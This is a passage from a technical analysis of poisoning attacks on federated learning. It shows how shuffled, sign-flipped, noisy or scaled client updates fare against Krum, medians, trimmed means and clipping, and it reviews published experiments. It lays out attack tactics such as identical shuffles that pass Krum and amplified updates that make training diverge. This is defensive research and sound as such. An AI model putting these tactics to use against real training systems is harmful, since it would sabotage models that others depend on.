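In a whole-vector shuffle, the attacker draws one random permutation $\pi$ of the $d$ positions and sends the vector $y$ with $y_k = x_{\pi(k)}$. A within-layer shuffle uses a separate permutation for each layer, so every value stays in its layer. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the image. A within-filter shuffle reorders only the weights inside each filter. A filter shuffle can also move whole filters within a layer without reordering the weights inside them.

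All of these send exactly the honest numbers, so any statistic that ignores position is unchanged. The narrower shuffles preserve more.

| Corruption | Total length | Histogram of values | Share of positive entries | Length of each layer | Length of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | same | mirrored | swapped with share of negatives | same | same |
| Whole-vector shuffle | same | same | same | changes | changes |
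| Within-layer shuffle | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Within-filter shuffle | same | same | same | same | same |
| Additive noise | changes | changes | usually changes | changes | changes |

The layer lengths matter because layers differ in scale. After a whole-vector shuffle, every large layer has entries of about the same typical size, so a layer whose honest entries were ten times that size shrinks to about a tenth of its honest length. The attacker can avoid this, with no downside, by shuffling within each layer.

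### The cosine between an update and its shuffle

The inner product of $x$ with its shuffle is $\sum_k x_k x_{\pi(k)}$. Each entry is equally likely to meet any entry, itself included. If $\mu$ is the average entry and $\omega^2$ the average squared entry, the expected inner product is therefore $d\mu^2$. The squared length is $d\omega^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(x,y) = \frac{\mu^2}{\omega^2} = r, \qquad \text{with standard deviation}\quad \frac{1-r}{\sqrt{d-1}}.$$

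The second formula comes from a theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz on sums over a random permutation. *Moments of Magic Squares* (Mathewson, 2026) uses the same theorem to study random arrangements of numbers in a grid. The formula needs its own theorem because a shuffle draws entries without replacement, so they are not independent. The textbook *An Introduction to Permutation Processes* (2024) warns that results for independent samples do not carry over directly.

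The vector $(3, -1, -2)$ illustrates both formulas. Its entries average zero, and its six orderings have cosines of 1, 0.93, −0.14, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.79 with the original. These cosines average exactly 0, and their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. With a million entries, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 0.001. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.01 is then at most 1%, whatever the entries are. The true chance is normally far smaller, since the distribution is close to Gaussian unless a few entries dominate. The condition Mathewson quotes from Hoeffding for this approximation is that no single entry's share of the squared length should be comparable to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is a thousandth here.

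The ratio $r$ is small when the positive and negative entries roughly cancel. If the average entry is a tenth of the entries' standard deviation, $r$ is about 0.01. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that honest gradients of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, have about as many positive as negative entries. This suggests a small $r$ but does not prove it, because a few large entries could shift the average. Small worked examples can mislead. The vector (4, 5, 6) has only positive entries and an $r$ of 0.97, so shuffling barely changes its direction.

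When a shuffle moves weights only within groups, the expected cosine is the average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the squared length. If signs are random, a group of $m$ weights has an expected ratio of $1/m$, because a shuffle leaves one of the $m$ in place on average. Smaller groups therefore keep more of the direction, so shuffling within 3×3 blocks gives an expected cosine of about 0.11, while shuffling within filters of 576 weights gives about 0.002.

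These results assume a random order, but a client that chooses the order can do much more damage. It gets the lowest cosine any reordering can reach by putting its smallest value where the largest was, its second smallest where the second largest was, and so on. For a histogram symmetric about zero, that cosine is −1 and the result is indistinguishable from a sign flip. In the three-entry example, the lowest cosine is −0.79. The reordering leaves the share of positive entries unchanged, even when that share is far from half.

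For a random shuffle with a cosine near zero, the squared distance from the original is

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2\lVert x\rVert^2(1-\cos(x,y)) \approx 2\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

compared with $4\lVert x\rVert^2$ for a flip. A shuffled update is therefore less of an outlier than a flipped one, and also less harmful when the server accepts it.

### The mean slows down but keeps its direction

Averaged over all permutations, a shuffled update is a constant vector with $\mu$ in every entry. When $\mu$ is near zero, the attackers contribute almost nothing on average, and the expected mean is about $0.75g$. A plain flip by the same 5 clients leaves $0.5g$. The expected component of a random whole-vector shuffle along $g$ is never negative, because $r$ cannot be negative. Shuffling therefore does not reverse the expected direction at any Byzantine fraction, whereas flipping reverses it above a threshold.

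In any one round, the shuffled vectors still add a disturbance almost at right angles to $g$. If all 5 attackers send the same shuffled vector, the disturbance is 0.25 times as long as $g$. If they shuffle independently, their disturbances partly cancel, which divides this length by $\sqrt5$, to about 0.11 times that of $g$. Both figures ignore the errors $e_i$.

When those errors are much larger than $g$, as they often are, the disturbance is hard to distinguish from them, and the main harm is the loss of signal. If the attackers shuffle independently, the mean then has the same ratio of squared signal to noise variance as an average over about 11 honest clients. The equivalent number is 5.6 if all attackers send the same shuffled vector, 5 if they flip signs independently, and 15 if the server removes them.

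Attackers can also choose whether to redraw the permutation each round or keep the same one. Suppose $g$ stays the same for 100 rounds. The honest signal then adds up to 75 times the length of $g$. A shared shuffle redrawn every round adds up to only about 2.5 times the length of $g$, because its steps point in unrelated directions. If the attackers keep one permutation throughout, the steps all point the same way and add up to 25 times the length of $g$. Real gradients turn as the model changes, so the gap would be smaller, but a fixed permutation should still do more harm than one redrawn every round.

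Even a fixed shuffle cannot reverse the mean if attackers are in the minority. Reordering a gradient's entries preserves its length, so the attackers' contribution along $g$ is at worst $-b\lVert g\rVert$, where $b$ is the Byzantine fraction, and at least $(1-2b)g$ remains along the honest direction. The sorted reordering described above attains this bound, as does sign-flipping.

Amplifying the shuffle makes the disturbance larger without changing the expected direction. If 5 attackers send a common shuffled vector at 10 times its length, the disturbance is 2.5 times as long as $g$. For a loss with curvature at most $\lambda$, the usual bound on one gradient step then guarantees an expected decrease only for step sizes below about $0.22/\lambda$, compared with $2/\lambda$ for honest clients. An amplified shuffle can therefore make training diverge through its size alone. Norm clipping prevents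 this but has no effect on a plain shuffle.

### Krum selects shuffles more readily than flips

In units of $V$, and with the cosine of every shuffle taken as zero, the expected squared distances are:

- 2 between two honest updates
- $2 + 2\rho$ between an honest update and a shuffled one
- $2 + 2\rho$ between two updates that attackers shuffled independently
- 2 between two attackers' updates reordered by the same permutation
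- 0 between two copies of one shuffled vector

Independent shufflers get no help from one another, unlike independent flippers, whose updates cluster. An independent shuffle has a Krum score of $26 + 26\rho$, against 26 for an honest update. If the 5 attackers all send copies of one shuffled vector, 4 of the 13 distances in the sum drop to zero and the score is

$$9\,(2+2\rho) = 18 + 18\rho,$$

which beats 26 when $\rho < 8/18$, or about 0.44. In general the threshold is

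$$\rho < \frac{f-1}{n-2f-1},$$

exactly twice the one for identical flips. With 8 attackers among 20 it is 2.3, and with 2 it is only 0.07.

So there is a range, from 0.22 to 0.44 in this case, in which Krum should reject identical flips but accept identical shuffles. It then returns a vector that has the length of an honest update but is at right angles to $g$. The model moves without descending, and the loss may rise slowly because of the curvature of the loss surface. An accepted flip does more damage because it increases the loss directly.

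Attackers do not need to coordinate if they halve the length of their shuffled vectors. Independent shuffles at half length score $13.25 + 13.25\rho$, and Krum selects one of them for $\rho$ up to about 0.96, compared with 0.63 for flips at half length. Multi-Krum with 15 selected updates includes all 5 copies of the same shuffled vector when $\rho$ is below 0.44, and then outputs $0.67g$ plus a disturbance. This keeps slightly less of $g$ than the undefended mean does, but twice the $g/3$ that remains after identical flips.

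These thresholds use the same assumptions as those for flips, but the predicted distances to shuffled vectors are more reliable than those between honest updates. The Wald–Wolfowitz formula applies to a shuffled vector and any fixed vector, so a random shuffle has a near-zero cosine with each honest update even if gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions.

### Median, trimmed mean and the other rules

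In a coordinate-wise rule, the value an attacker supplies for one entry comes from some other, random position in its update. Suppose the honest values of that entry have mean $m > 0$ and spread $\sigma$, and the attacker's histogram is Gaussian around zero with the same spread. The median $z$ then solves

$$0.75\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m}{\sigma}\right) + 0.25\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma}\right) = \frac12.$$

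The table lists the solution and the corresponding results for the other two rules, in units of $\sigma$, assuming many clients with independent shuffles.

| Honest average $m$ | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, a quarter dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.57 | 4.45 |

For weak entries all three rules give $0.75m$, so the median protects no better than the mean, just as with flips. In the bottom row, a shuffle reduces the median and trimmed mean by the same amount as a flip, because every attacking value is already below the honest ones and lowering it further doesn't change either result. In the rows between, the shuffle does less damage than the flip.

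The equal-spread assumption hides an effect specific to whole-vector shuffles. Let the attacker's histogram have spread $\tau$. For a weak entry,

$$z \approx \frac{0.75\,m}{0.75 + 0.25\,\sigma/\tau}.$$

If the entry normally varies ten times as much as the typical entry, the attackers' values cluster near zero and hold the median at $0.23m$. If it varies a tenth as much, the median is $0.97m$. A whole-vector shuffle therefore suppresses layers with large gradients and has little effect on layers with small ones. A within-layer shuffle affects layers more evenly, because it replaces each value with one from the same layer, which has a similar scale. The whole-vector shuffle is cruder, and only its stronger effect on layers with large gradients may make it hurt the median more.

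The median does not reverse on average. When positive and negative entries balance, a shuffled entry has the right sign about half the time, so the expected majority has the right sign however few honest clients there are. But if all attackers send the same vector, they pull the median in each entry towards the same value. This shift is at most $0.43\sigma$, up or down at random, and can easily give weak entries the wrong sign in a given round.

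The geometric median behaves similarly on whole vectors. It returns $0.75g$ when the signal is weak, and when the signal is strong it falls about $0.25\sqrt V$ short of $g$ in the honest direction, compared with $0.35\sqrt V$ for flips. Identical shuffles also move it perpendicular to that direction by a similar amount. Centred clipping with a good reference point shortens a shuffled update less than a flipped one, because the shuffled update is closer to $g$, at a squared distance of $(1+2\rho)V$.

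### Noise has the same geometry and the wrong length

Random noise is also nearly perpendicular to the honest direction. *A Universal Metric of Dataset Similarity for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2024) explains this by concentration of measure, which makes independent high-dimensional vectors almost always close to orthogonal. However, noise and shuffled updates differ greatly in length.

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma_a$ in each of $d$ entries has a length of about $\sigma_a\sqrt d$. Xu and colleagues use $\sigma_a = 0.5$ in two attacks, a "random" attack that sends Gaussian noise in place of the gradient and a "noise" attack that adds it to the honest gradient. With a million entries, that noise has a length of about 500. An honest update of length 1 has typical entries of about 0.001, so the noise in each entry must be about that small to stay inconspicuous. For a distance-based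 rule, replacement noise of exactly that size is equivalent to a random shuffle. A shuffling client matches the size without tuning because it reuses the entries of its own update.

Additive noise is weaker than replacement noise of the same size in one respect, because it leaves the honest gradient in the update. The expected mean remains $g$, and the attack only adds variance. If the added noise is as long as the honest update, the sum is 1.41 times as long and has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Under Krum, an update with independent additive noise always scores worse on average than an honest one, since the noise increases its distance to every other update. Five attackers who all send the same noisy vector can get Krum to select it, but only if the squared length of the noise is below about $0.89V$. Very large independent noise, whether additive or replacement, hardly moves the median,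 for the same reason that amplifying a flip does not help against it.

Xu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the claim that large noise is easy to reject. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. Plain averaging reached a best accuracy of 93.2% without an attack, 44.5% under the random attack and 46.3% under the noise attack, while Multi-Krum stayed at about 92.8% under both attacks. The nearly equal damage to the mean suggests that the length of the malicious gradients caused the harm, and that the honest gradient left inside an additive attack was too small to help. We can infer little about shuffles from these results, because shuffling adds no length for Multi-Krum to detect.

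### Which checks can detect a shuffle

Shuffling an update doesn't change its length, so a check on length alone can't detect it. The SignGuard filter of Xu and colleagues first accepts updates whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median, and a shuffled update passes whenever the honest one would have. The filter then groups clients by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries on a random tenth of the coordinates. A sign flip swaps the positive and negative proportions, which is detectable if they differ. Shuffling the whole vector leaves all three proportions the same except for sampling error, so this step should miss shuffles even where it catches flips.

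SignGuard also has trouble with flips on ResNet-18, where gradients have about as many positive signs as negative ones. The plain version accepted 39% of flipped gradients and 69% of honest ones. A variant that also uses cosine similarity accepted 10% of flipped gradients and 76% of honest ones. The server can compare each gradient with the previous round's aggregate, which is presumed correct, or use the median of each client's cosine similarities with the other clients. Cosine similarity should also expose many shuffles, because it depends on the position of each value.

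*RAIN* (2026) lists FLTrust and FLAME among defences that compare directions by cosine, and FLOD as one that compares signs entry by entry. FLTrust weights each client's update by its cosine to an update the server computes on clean data, with negative values set to zero, so a sign-flipped update gets no weight and a shuffled one almost none. When signs are compared instead, a shuffled update agrees with a trusted update on about half the entries if positive and negative signs are equally common, while an honest update agrees on more than half.

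How well this works depends on the cosines between honest updates, which are $\rho/(1+\rho)$ in the model. At $\rho = 1$ the cosine is 0.5, well above a shuffled update's 0, but at $\rho = 0.02$ it is only about 0.02. Measured cosines vary widely. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that the cosines between honest FedSGD updates were very scattered, and many were negative, on both IID and non-IID data, while FedAvg updates on IID data pointed in almost the same direction. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021), however, found that FedAvg updates were almost orthogonal on average, most clearly on Stack Overflow, a dataset of forum posts divided by user.

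The two FedAvg results are compatible if the users' data differed much more than the IID samples did. *On Large-Cohort Training* also reports that the length of the average update fell as $1/\sqrt M$ for $M$ clients. In the model, the average has squared length $(\rho + 1/M)V$, so that pattern requires $\rho$ to be well below $1/M$, which is 0.02 for the baseline of 50 clients. With $\rho$ that small, Krum would easily accept identical shuffles, and a threshold on pairwise cosines would reject honest clients along with shufflers.

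Honest and shuffled updates are easier to tell apart by their cosine with a good estimate of $g$. At $\rho = 0.02$, an honest update has an expected cosine of about 0.14 with $g$ itself, while a shuffled update with a million centred entries still has a cosine of 0 ± 0.001. That narrow spread may also help reveal shuffling. Where honest cosines vary widely, as in FedSGD, a client whose cosine with every other client is within a few thousandths of zero in every round would look unnatural. Whether a filter based on this would work is an open question.

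None of these comparisons is possible if a privacy system hides the updates. *RAIN* argues that defences based on direction or a client's reputation fail when a protocol anonymises and shuffles the gradients before the server sees them.

### Reordering that leaves the network unchanged

Not every reordering of a network's parameters does damage. The hidden units of a layer have no natural order, so one can renumber them without changing what the network computes. For a network with one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this as

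$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\phi(w_{\pi(j)}^\top u + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\phi(w_j^\top u + b_j),$$

where $u$ is the input, $\phi$ the activation function, and unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$. The two sides add the same terms in a different order. This is permutation symmetry. It works because $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out, so permuting before or after it gives the same result. In the terms of the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), the renumbered network is a different point in parameter space with the same function.

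For a shuffle to leave the network's function unchanged, the outgoing weights must follow the same order as the incoming weights and biases. *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extends this rule to deep networks, where each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ becomes $\Pi_l W_l \Pi_{l-1}^\top$ for permutation matrices $\Pi_l$, and the network's inputs and outputs stay in place. In convolutional networks the units are whole channels, and in residual networks the shortcut connections must follow the same order.

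A random coordinate shuffle almost never meets this condition. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters, which can be arranged in about $10^{355{,}000}$ ways. Only $100!$ of these arrangements, about $10^{158}$, simply renumber the hidden units. The rest mix weights from different units, or weights with biases.

The permutation symmetry applies to the complete model $w + \Delta$, where $w$ is the model the server sent and $\Delta$ is the client's change, so it does not make a consistent reordering of an update safe either. If a client renumbers the units only in $\Delta$, the server adds changes meant for one unit to the weights of another, and the network's function changes. If a client renumbers its complete model, the model works as well as before, but the implied update is $(\Pi w - w) + \Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ here is the permutation of the full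 parameter vector. When the renumbering moves most of the weights, this update has a length of roughly $1.4\lVert w\rVert$, usually far longer than an honest change.

The mean then combines unrelated units. If two hidden units have incoming weights 1 and −1, and half the clients return them swapped, both average to 0. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that honest clients can develop a milder form of this misalignment during local training, more so with non-IID data. They add a fixed signal to each unit that depends on its position, which breaks the symmetry and makes units less likely to swap places.

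Reordering is also harmless to the server's aggregation if every client applies the same permutation. The distances between updates and the rankings within each coordinate stay the same, so the mean, the median and Krum return the same result in the new order. An attacker's shuffle does harm because the honest clients do not share it. Some systems use a shared permutation for privacy. In *Neural Network Shuffling for Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024), clients share a secret shuffling rule so that the server cannot read private data out of their weights. In *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021), clients shuffle their updates in a common secret order and undo it after aggregation.

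Cheng and colleagues also split each update across several servers. They count Krum among the rules their system supports unchanged, reasoning that it works entry by entry. The median does work that way, but Krum compares whole updates, so servers that each run it on their own piece may select different clients.

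## Experiments comparing sign flips, noise and scaling under common rules

Four studies have each run several of these attacks under the same conditions, so their results can test many of the predictions for flips, noise and scaling. None of them includes a shuffling attack. The broadest comparison is by Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), who tested the mean and eight more elaborate rules on two datasets, with IID and non-IID data, under both FedSGD and FedAvg.

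### The 2023 comparison

Five of the 20 clients were Byzantine. On CIFAR-10 the clients trained a compact convolutional transformer, a small image classifier that combines convolutional filters with attention, and on MNIST a two-layer network without convolutions. FedSGD ran for 6,000 rounds and FedAvg for 600, with 50 local steps in each. The results depend heavily on how strong the authors made each attack:

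- A flipping client sends the negative gradient in FedSGD and climbs the loss for all 50 local steps in FedAvg.
- A noisy client adds a Gaussian value with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 to each entry of its update.
- IPM clients send the honest average multiplied by −0.5 or by −100.

The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with IID data, first for FedSGD and then for FedAvg. Clustering is the filter based on cosine similarity. ClippedClustering, introduced in the same study, also clips update norms at the median seen so far.

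| Rule | No attack | Sign flip | Noise | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.4 / 80.2 | 57.6 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 81.2 / 76.2 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Krum | 67.5 / 72.0 | 65.2 / 70.4 | 60.3 / 71.9 | 58.2 / 54.5 | 50.6 / 72.3 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 / 72.9 | 65.3 / 10.0 | 22.6 / 71.9 | 59.4 / 49.8 | 36.8 / 69.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 / 80.7 | 68.8 / 73.9 | 10.0 / 75.4 | 44.4 / 66.4 | 33.3 / 65.0 |
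| Trimmed mean | 82.1 / 80.8 | 68.5 / 66.5 | 16.3 / 73.1 | 51.3 / 73.4 | 35.0 / 61.1 |
| Centred clipping | 82.2 / 80.0 | 15.8 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 24.7 | 81.2 / 77.8 | 8.8 / 10.0 |
| Clustering | 81.8 / 80.2 | 61.9 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 79.6 / 77.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.6 / 79.7 | 77.9 / 78.0 | 73.9 / 78.8 | 80.3 / 78.8 | 81.3 / 78.4 |

With FedAvg, the mean drops to 10%, the level of random guessing, under both flips and noise. The coordinate-wise median keeps 73.9% and 75.4%.

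### Why the same flip is worse under FedAvg

Under flips, the mean keeps 57.6% accuracy in FedSGD but collapses in FedAvg. The length of the flipping clients' updates can explain the difference. When a quarter of the clients flip, the expected mean reverses once their updates are more than three times as long as honest ones. In the quadratic model, 50 reversed steps produce updates that long when the step size times the curvature is above about 0.0225. The study started with a step size of 0.1, so a curvature of 0.23 would be enough.

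Li, Ngai and Voigt also varied the number of attackers and found that a single sign-flipping client among 20 damaged clustering and centred clipping under FedAvg. If those rules behaved roughly like the mean, that client's update must have been at least about 19 times as long as an honest one.

The theory predicts the FedSGD results less well. A plain flip by a quarter of the clients should halve the expected mean, and IPM with ε = 0.5 should multiply it by 0.625. These factors are close, yet accuracy is 57.6% under the plain flip and 81.2% under IPM. Noise explains part of the gap, because IPM shrinks the honest average together with its noise, whereas independent flips leave the noise at full size. But even under flips, the mean is as informative as an average over 5 honest clients with 64 images each, or 320 images in total, which is normally a large enough batch to train on.

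A more likely cause is that the attackers' gradients stop resembling the honest ones. The attackers hold a fixed set of 12,500 training images and push up the loss on those images. As the model fits the honest clients' images, the honest gradients shrink, while the attackers' gradients stay large because the model misclassifies their images. The honest gradients then no longer outweigh the attackers' by three to one. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the much smaller drop in accuracy on MNIST, from 97.1% to 95.2%, because images of the same digit look so alike that a model can hardly get worse on the attackers' images without getting worse on the honest clients' images too.

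MNIST is also a good test of the prediction that all rules perform alike when the signal is weak. Under FedSGD with IID data and sign flips, all nine rules, including the mean, finished with accuracy between 94.8% and 95.5%.

### The noise was not centred on zero

Noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 is very large for a gradient. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector would have a length of about 330. Because its mean is not zero, the noise also accumulates over rounds. With 5 noisy clients in FedAvg, every parameter shifts in the same direction by 0.025 per round on average, which adds up to 2.5 after 100 rounds, enough to ruin most trained networks.

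The constant push may also explain the most surprising result in the table, which is that in FedSGD the coordinate-wise median's accuracy falls to 10.0% under noise but stays at 68.8% under flips. Very large noise should hardly move a median if it is centred on zero, but here about 62% of the noisy values are positive and 38% negative, and nearly all lie outside the range of honest values. If a quarter of the clients send such values, the median of each coordinate moves up by about a tenth of the honest spread in every round.

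In FedAvg with IID data, honest updates nearly agree, so a shift of a tenth of their spread is small compared with the signal. In FedSGD, the spread is large compared with the signal, and the shift gives the wrong sign to any entry whose true value is negative and small. Sign flips only shrink such entries. Krum avoids the bias as long as it selects an honest client, and it keeps 60.3%. Testing the same noise centred on zero would show whether this explanation is right, but the study has only one noise setting.

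### Krum and the median against colluders

The median's results under IPM fit the theory well. With ε = 0.5, all the attackers send the same small reversed value, $-0.5m$, in each entry, where $m$ is the honest average. The median returns exactly that value wherever $m$ is below about 0.29 of the honest spread. With ε = 100, the median returns $m$ minus 0.43 of the spread, which reverses weak entries by a larger amount. The larger ε should therefore do more harm, and it does in all four IID settings, although the difference is only a point or two in three of them.

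For Krum, by contrast, the theory predicts that a small ε is more dangerous. In FedAvg on CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy falls from 72.0% to 54.5% at ε = 0.5 but stays at 72.3% at ε = 100. Even one client using ε = 0.5 lowers Krum's accuracy by about 10%.

This result may still be consistent with the model, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls as training succeeds. The model predicts that Krum selects colluders with ε = 0.5 only when the ratio is below about 0.84. Honest FedAvg updates on IID data point in almost the same direction, so the ratio should start above that threshold. Krum may improve the global model until the ratio drops below it, then start selecting attackers who push the global model back. Accuracy would then settle below what honest training reaches.

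The MNIST results give indirect evidence of which clients Krum selected. In FedAvg with IID data, Krum scored exactly 95.35% under each of four attacks: flips, noise, IPM with ε = 100 and mislabeled training images. The scores would match if the runs shared a random seed and Krum rejected every attacker in every round, since all four runs would then follow the same path. In FedSGD, Krum scored 96.15% under both noise and IPM with ε = 100, but 95.51% under flips. The gap was wider with non-IID data, at 81.54% under both noise and IPM and 66.37% under flips. Krum therefore probably accepted some plain flips in FedSGD and none of the longer climbing updates in FedAvg, as the distance calculation predicts.

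The geometric median's 10.0% accuracy under FedAvg sign flips is inconsistent with related results in the same study. AutoGM, a weighted variant, kept 71.4%, and both kept about 95% on MNIST. The cause may be numerical overflow, though this is a guess. Climbing the loss for 50 steps can produce numbers too large for a computer to represent, and an iterative approximation of the median could pass them on to the model.

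Centred clipping does badly, possibly because of its radius. On MNIST with FedSGD and IID data, its scores are within 0.01 points of the mean's without an attack, under sign flips and under IPM with ε = 0.5, so the radius was probably too wide to clip anything except extreme updates. After clipping, each extreme update would still move the result by a twentieth of a very large radius. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform.

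The table reports each result as a single number with no range, and some of the differences look due to chance. In FedSGD on CIFAR-10, Krum should reject both the noise and IPM with ε = 100 every time, yet its two scores are ten points apart. With non-IID data, centred clipping scores 53.4% without an attack and 80.2% with one. Small differences between rules are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

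### Non-IID data

The next table repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison for strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1), with the rules that tell us most.

| Rule | No attack | Sign flip | Noise | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.2 / 63.4 | 26.5 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 79.4 / 56.9 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Krum | 10.0 / 27.1 | 17.5 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 21.8 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.0 / 21.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.0 / 57.6 | 10.0 / 48.6 | 10.1 / 42.6 | 10.0 / 20.6 | 10.0 / 17.0 |
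| Trimmed mean | 81.0 / 63.0 | 10.0 / 48.0 | 10.0 / 39.7 | 10.0 / 30.9 | 10.0 / 18.6 |
| ClippedClustering | 76.8 / 62.5 | 52.4 / 24.3 | 20.3 / 48.6 | 69.5 / 53.3 | 20.1 / 31.2 |

Sign flips now damage the mean far more in FedSGD, reducing accuracy to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.2% on MNIST. The formula that predicts half the signal will remain assumes that attackers and honest clients have the same expected gradient, which is false when only a few clients hold the data for each class. If the five attackers hold most of the images of one class, their flipped gradients outweigh the honest ones for that class, and the model unlearns it.

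The trimmed mean scores 81.0% without an attack and 10.0% under each of the four attacks in the table. This makes it more likely that it trimmed nothing when there were no attackers. When it drops five values at each end, it fails in the same way as the median.

Under IPM with ε = 0.5, the undefended mean beats every other rule in this table in both FedSGD and FedAvg, which supports the prediction that a failed defence can do more harm than no defence.

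### RSA and attacks of extreme size

The earliest of the four comparisons, by Li, Xu and colleagues in 2018, used much simpler models and much larger noise. Twenty workers, 4 or 8 of them Byzantine, trained a softmax regression classifier on MNIST. Besides the sign flips with a factor of −4, the study tested workers that replaced each entry of their message with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10,000. The classifier has 7,840 weights (784 pixels times ten digits), so a noisy message had a Euclidean norm of about 885,000.

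The results are curves and verbal rankings. Plain averaging failed under both sign flips and noise. Under sign flips, the geometric median and RSA, the authors' own method, performed about equally, and the coordinate-wise median did slightly worse. Under noise, RSA and the geometric median beat the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

That second ranking matches the one without any attack, where RSA and the geometric median were also close to ideal training and ahead of the other two. Noise of this size seems so easy to neutralise that the experiment mostly measures what each rule loses by ignoring honest updates. The comparison also favours all the rules, because the authors tuned the step sizes by hand, which a server under attack could not easily do.

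A third attack in the same study shows that a vector's length alone does not determine how much harm it does. Byzantine workers sent a vector with 100 in every entry, which has a Euclidean length of about 8,900, and plain averaging still worked. In softmax regression, only the differences between the classes' scores affect the prediction. Adding the same amount to every weight raises all ten scores equally, so the predictions do not change. A constant push does not cancel out this way in a deeper network, as the noise results from 2023 suggest.

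Li, Xu and colleagues tested sign-flipping and noise attacks only on IID data. In their non-IID test, the attackers copied an honest worker's message, so the results don't measure the effect of either attack.

### Scaling compared with reversal

Unlike those two studies, *FedSECA*, a 2025 workshop paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, tests an attack that scales an honest update upwards. In this attack, one of seven in the paper, the Byzantine clients send 10 times the average of the honest updates. In another, IPM, they send about −1.3 times that average. The two attacks differ only in this factor, so they are easy to compare. The study doesn't test plain noise or flipping each client's own update.

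Two clients were Byzantine in each of three federations:

- five clients training ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10
- seven clients adapting a pre-trained transformer to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images split by region
- six clients adapting a pre-trained convolutional network to FedISIC, a set of skin-lesion images split by hospital

Each cell lists the F1 score without an attack, then under scaling, then under IPM. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. A model that always gives the same answer on ten equally common classes scores about 0.02.

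| Rule | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | FedISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.04 / 0.53 |
| Krum | 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.22 / 0.06 |
| Geometric median | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.14 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.04 / 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.04 / 0.31 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 / 0.02 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.27 / 0.53 |
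| FedSECA | 0.81 / 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.46 |

Scaling ruins the mean in every case, even though the scaled updates point in the same direction as honest ones. With 2 of 5 clients attacking, the mean is 4.6 times the honest average. On a quadratic loss, the server then overshoots the minimum by more each round if one epoch of local training covers more than 43% of the distance to it.

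IPM multiplies the mean by 0.08 on CIFAR-10, 0.23 on FedISIC and 0.34 on EuroSAT. Damage is greatest on CIFAR-10 and least on EuroSAT, but the datasets and networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The CIFAR-10 result is also worse than the multiplier alone suggests, since a model that learns at 8% of the normal speed for 50 rounds should still beat a constant guess.

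Two of the failures have more to do with settings than with the rules. The trimmed mean dropped one of the five values (20%) at each end, although there were two attackers. Under scaling, a strong entry then averages two honest values with one ten times as large, which gives about four times the honest value. This is the under-trimming weakness from the theory, and dropping two values at each end would have avoided it.

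Krum's collapse under IPM on CIFAR-10 also follows from the number of clients and attackers. With 5 clients and 2 attackers, Krum scores each update by its distance to only $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$ nearest neighbour. If the two attackers send nearly the same vector, Krum selects one of their updates unless honest updates are practically identical. The original proof for Krum doesn't cover this case, because it requires more than $2f + 2 = 6$ clients.

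By the same logic, Krum should also select an update from two clients that both send 10 times the honest average, yet it scores the same under scaling as without an attack. The paper's formula has both attackers send the same vector, but its text describes scaling the original gradients. If each attacker scaled its own gradient, their updates would be far apart and Krum would reject them.

Implementation also affects how well the geometric median performs. With the usual three iterations, it scored 0.14 under the scaling attack on EuroSAT. A rule based on Huber loss, which treats distant updates like a geometric median and nearby ones like a mean, scored 0.96 with up to 100 iterations.

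### Separate defences for length and direction

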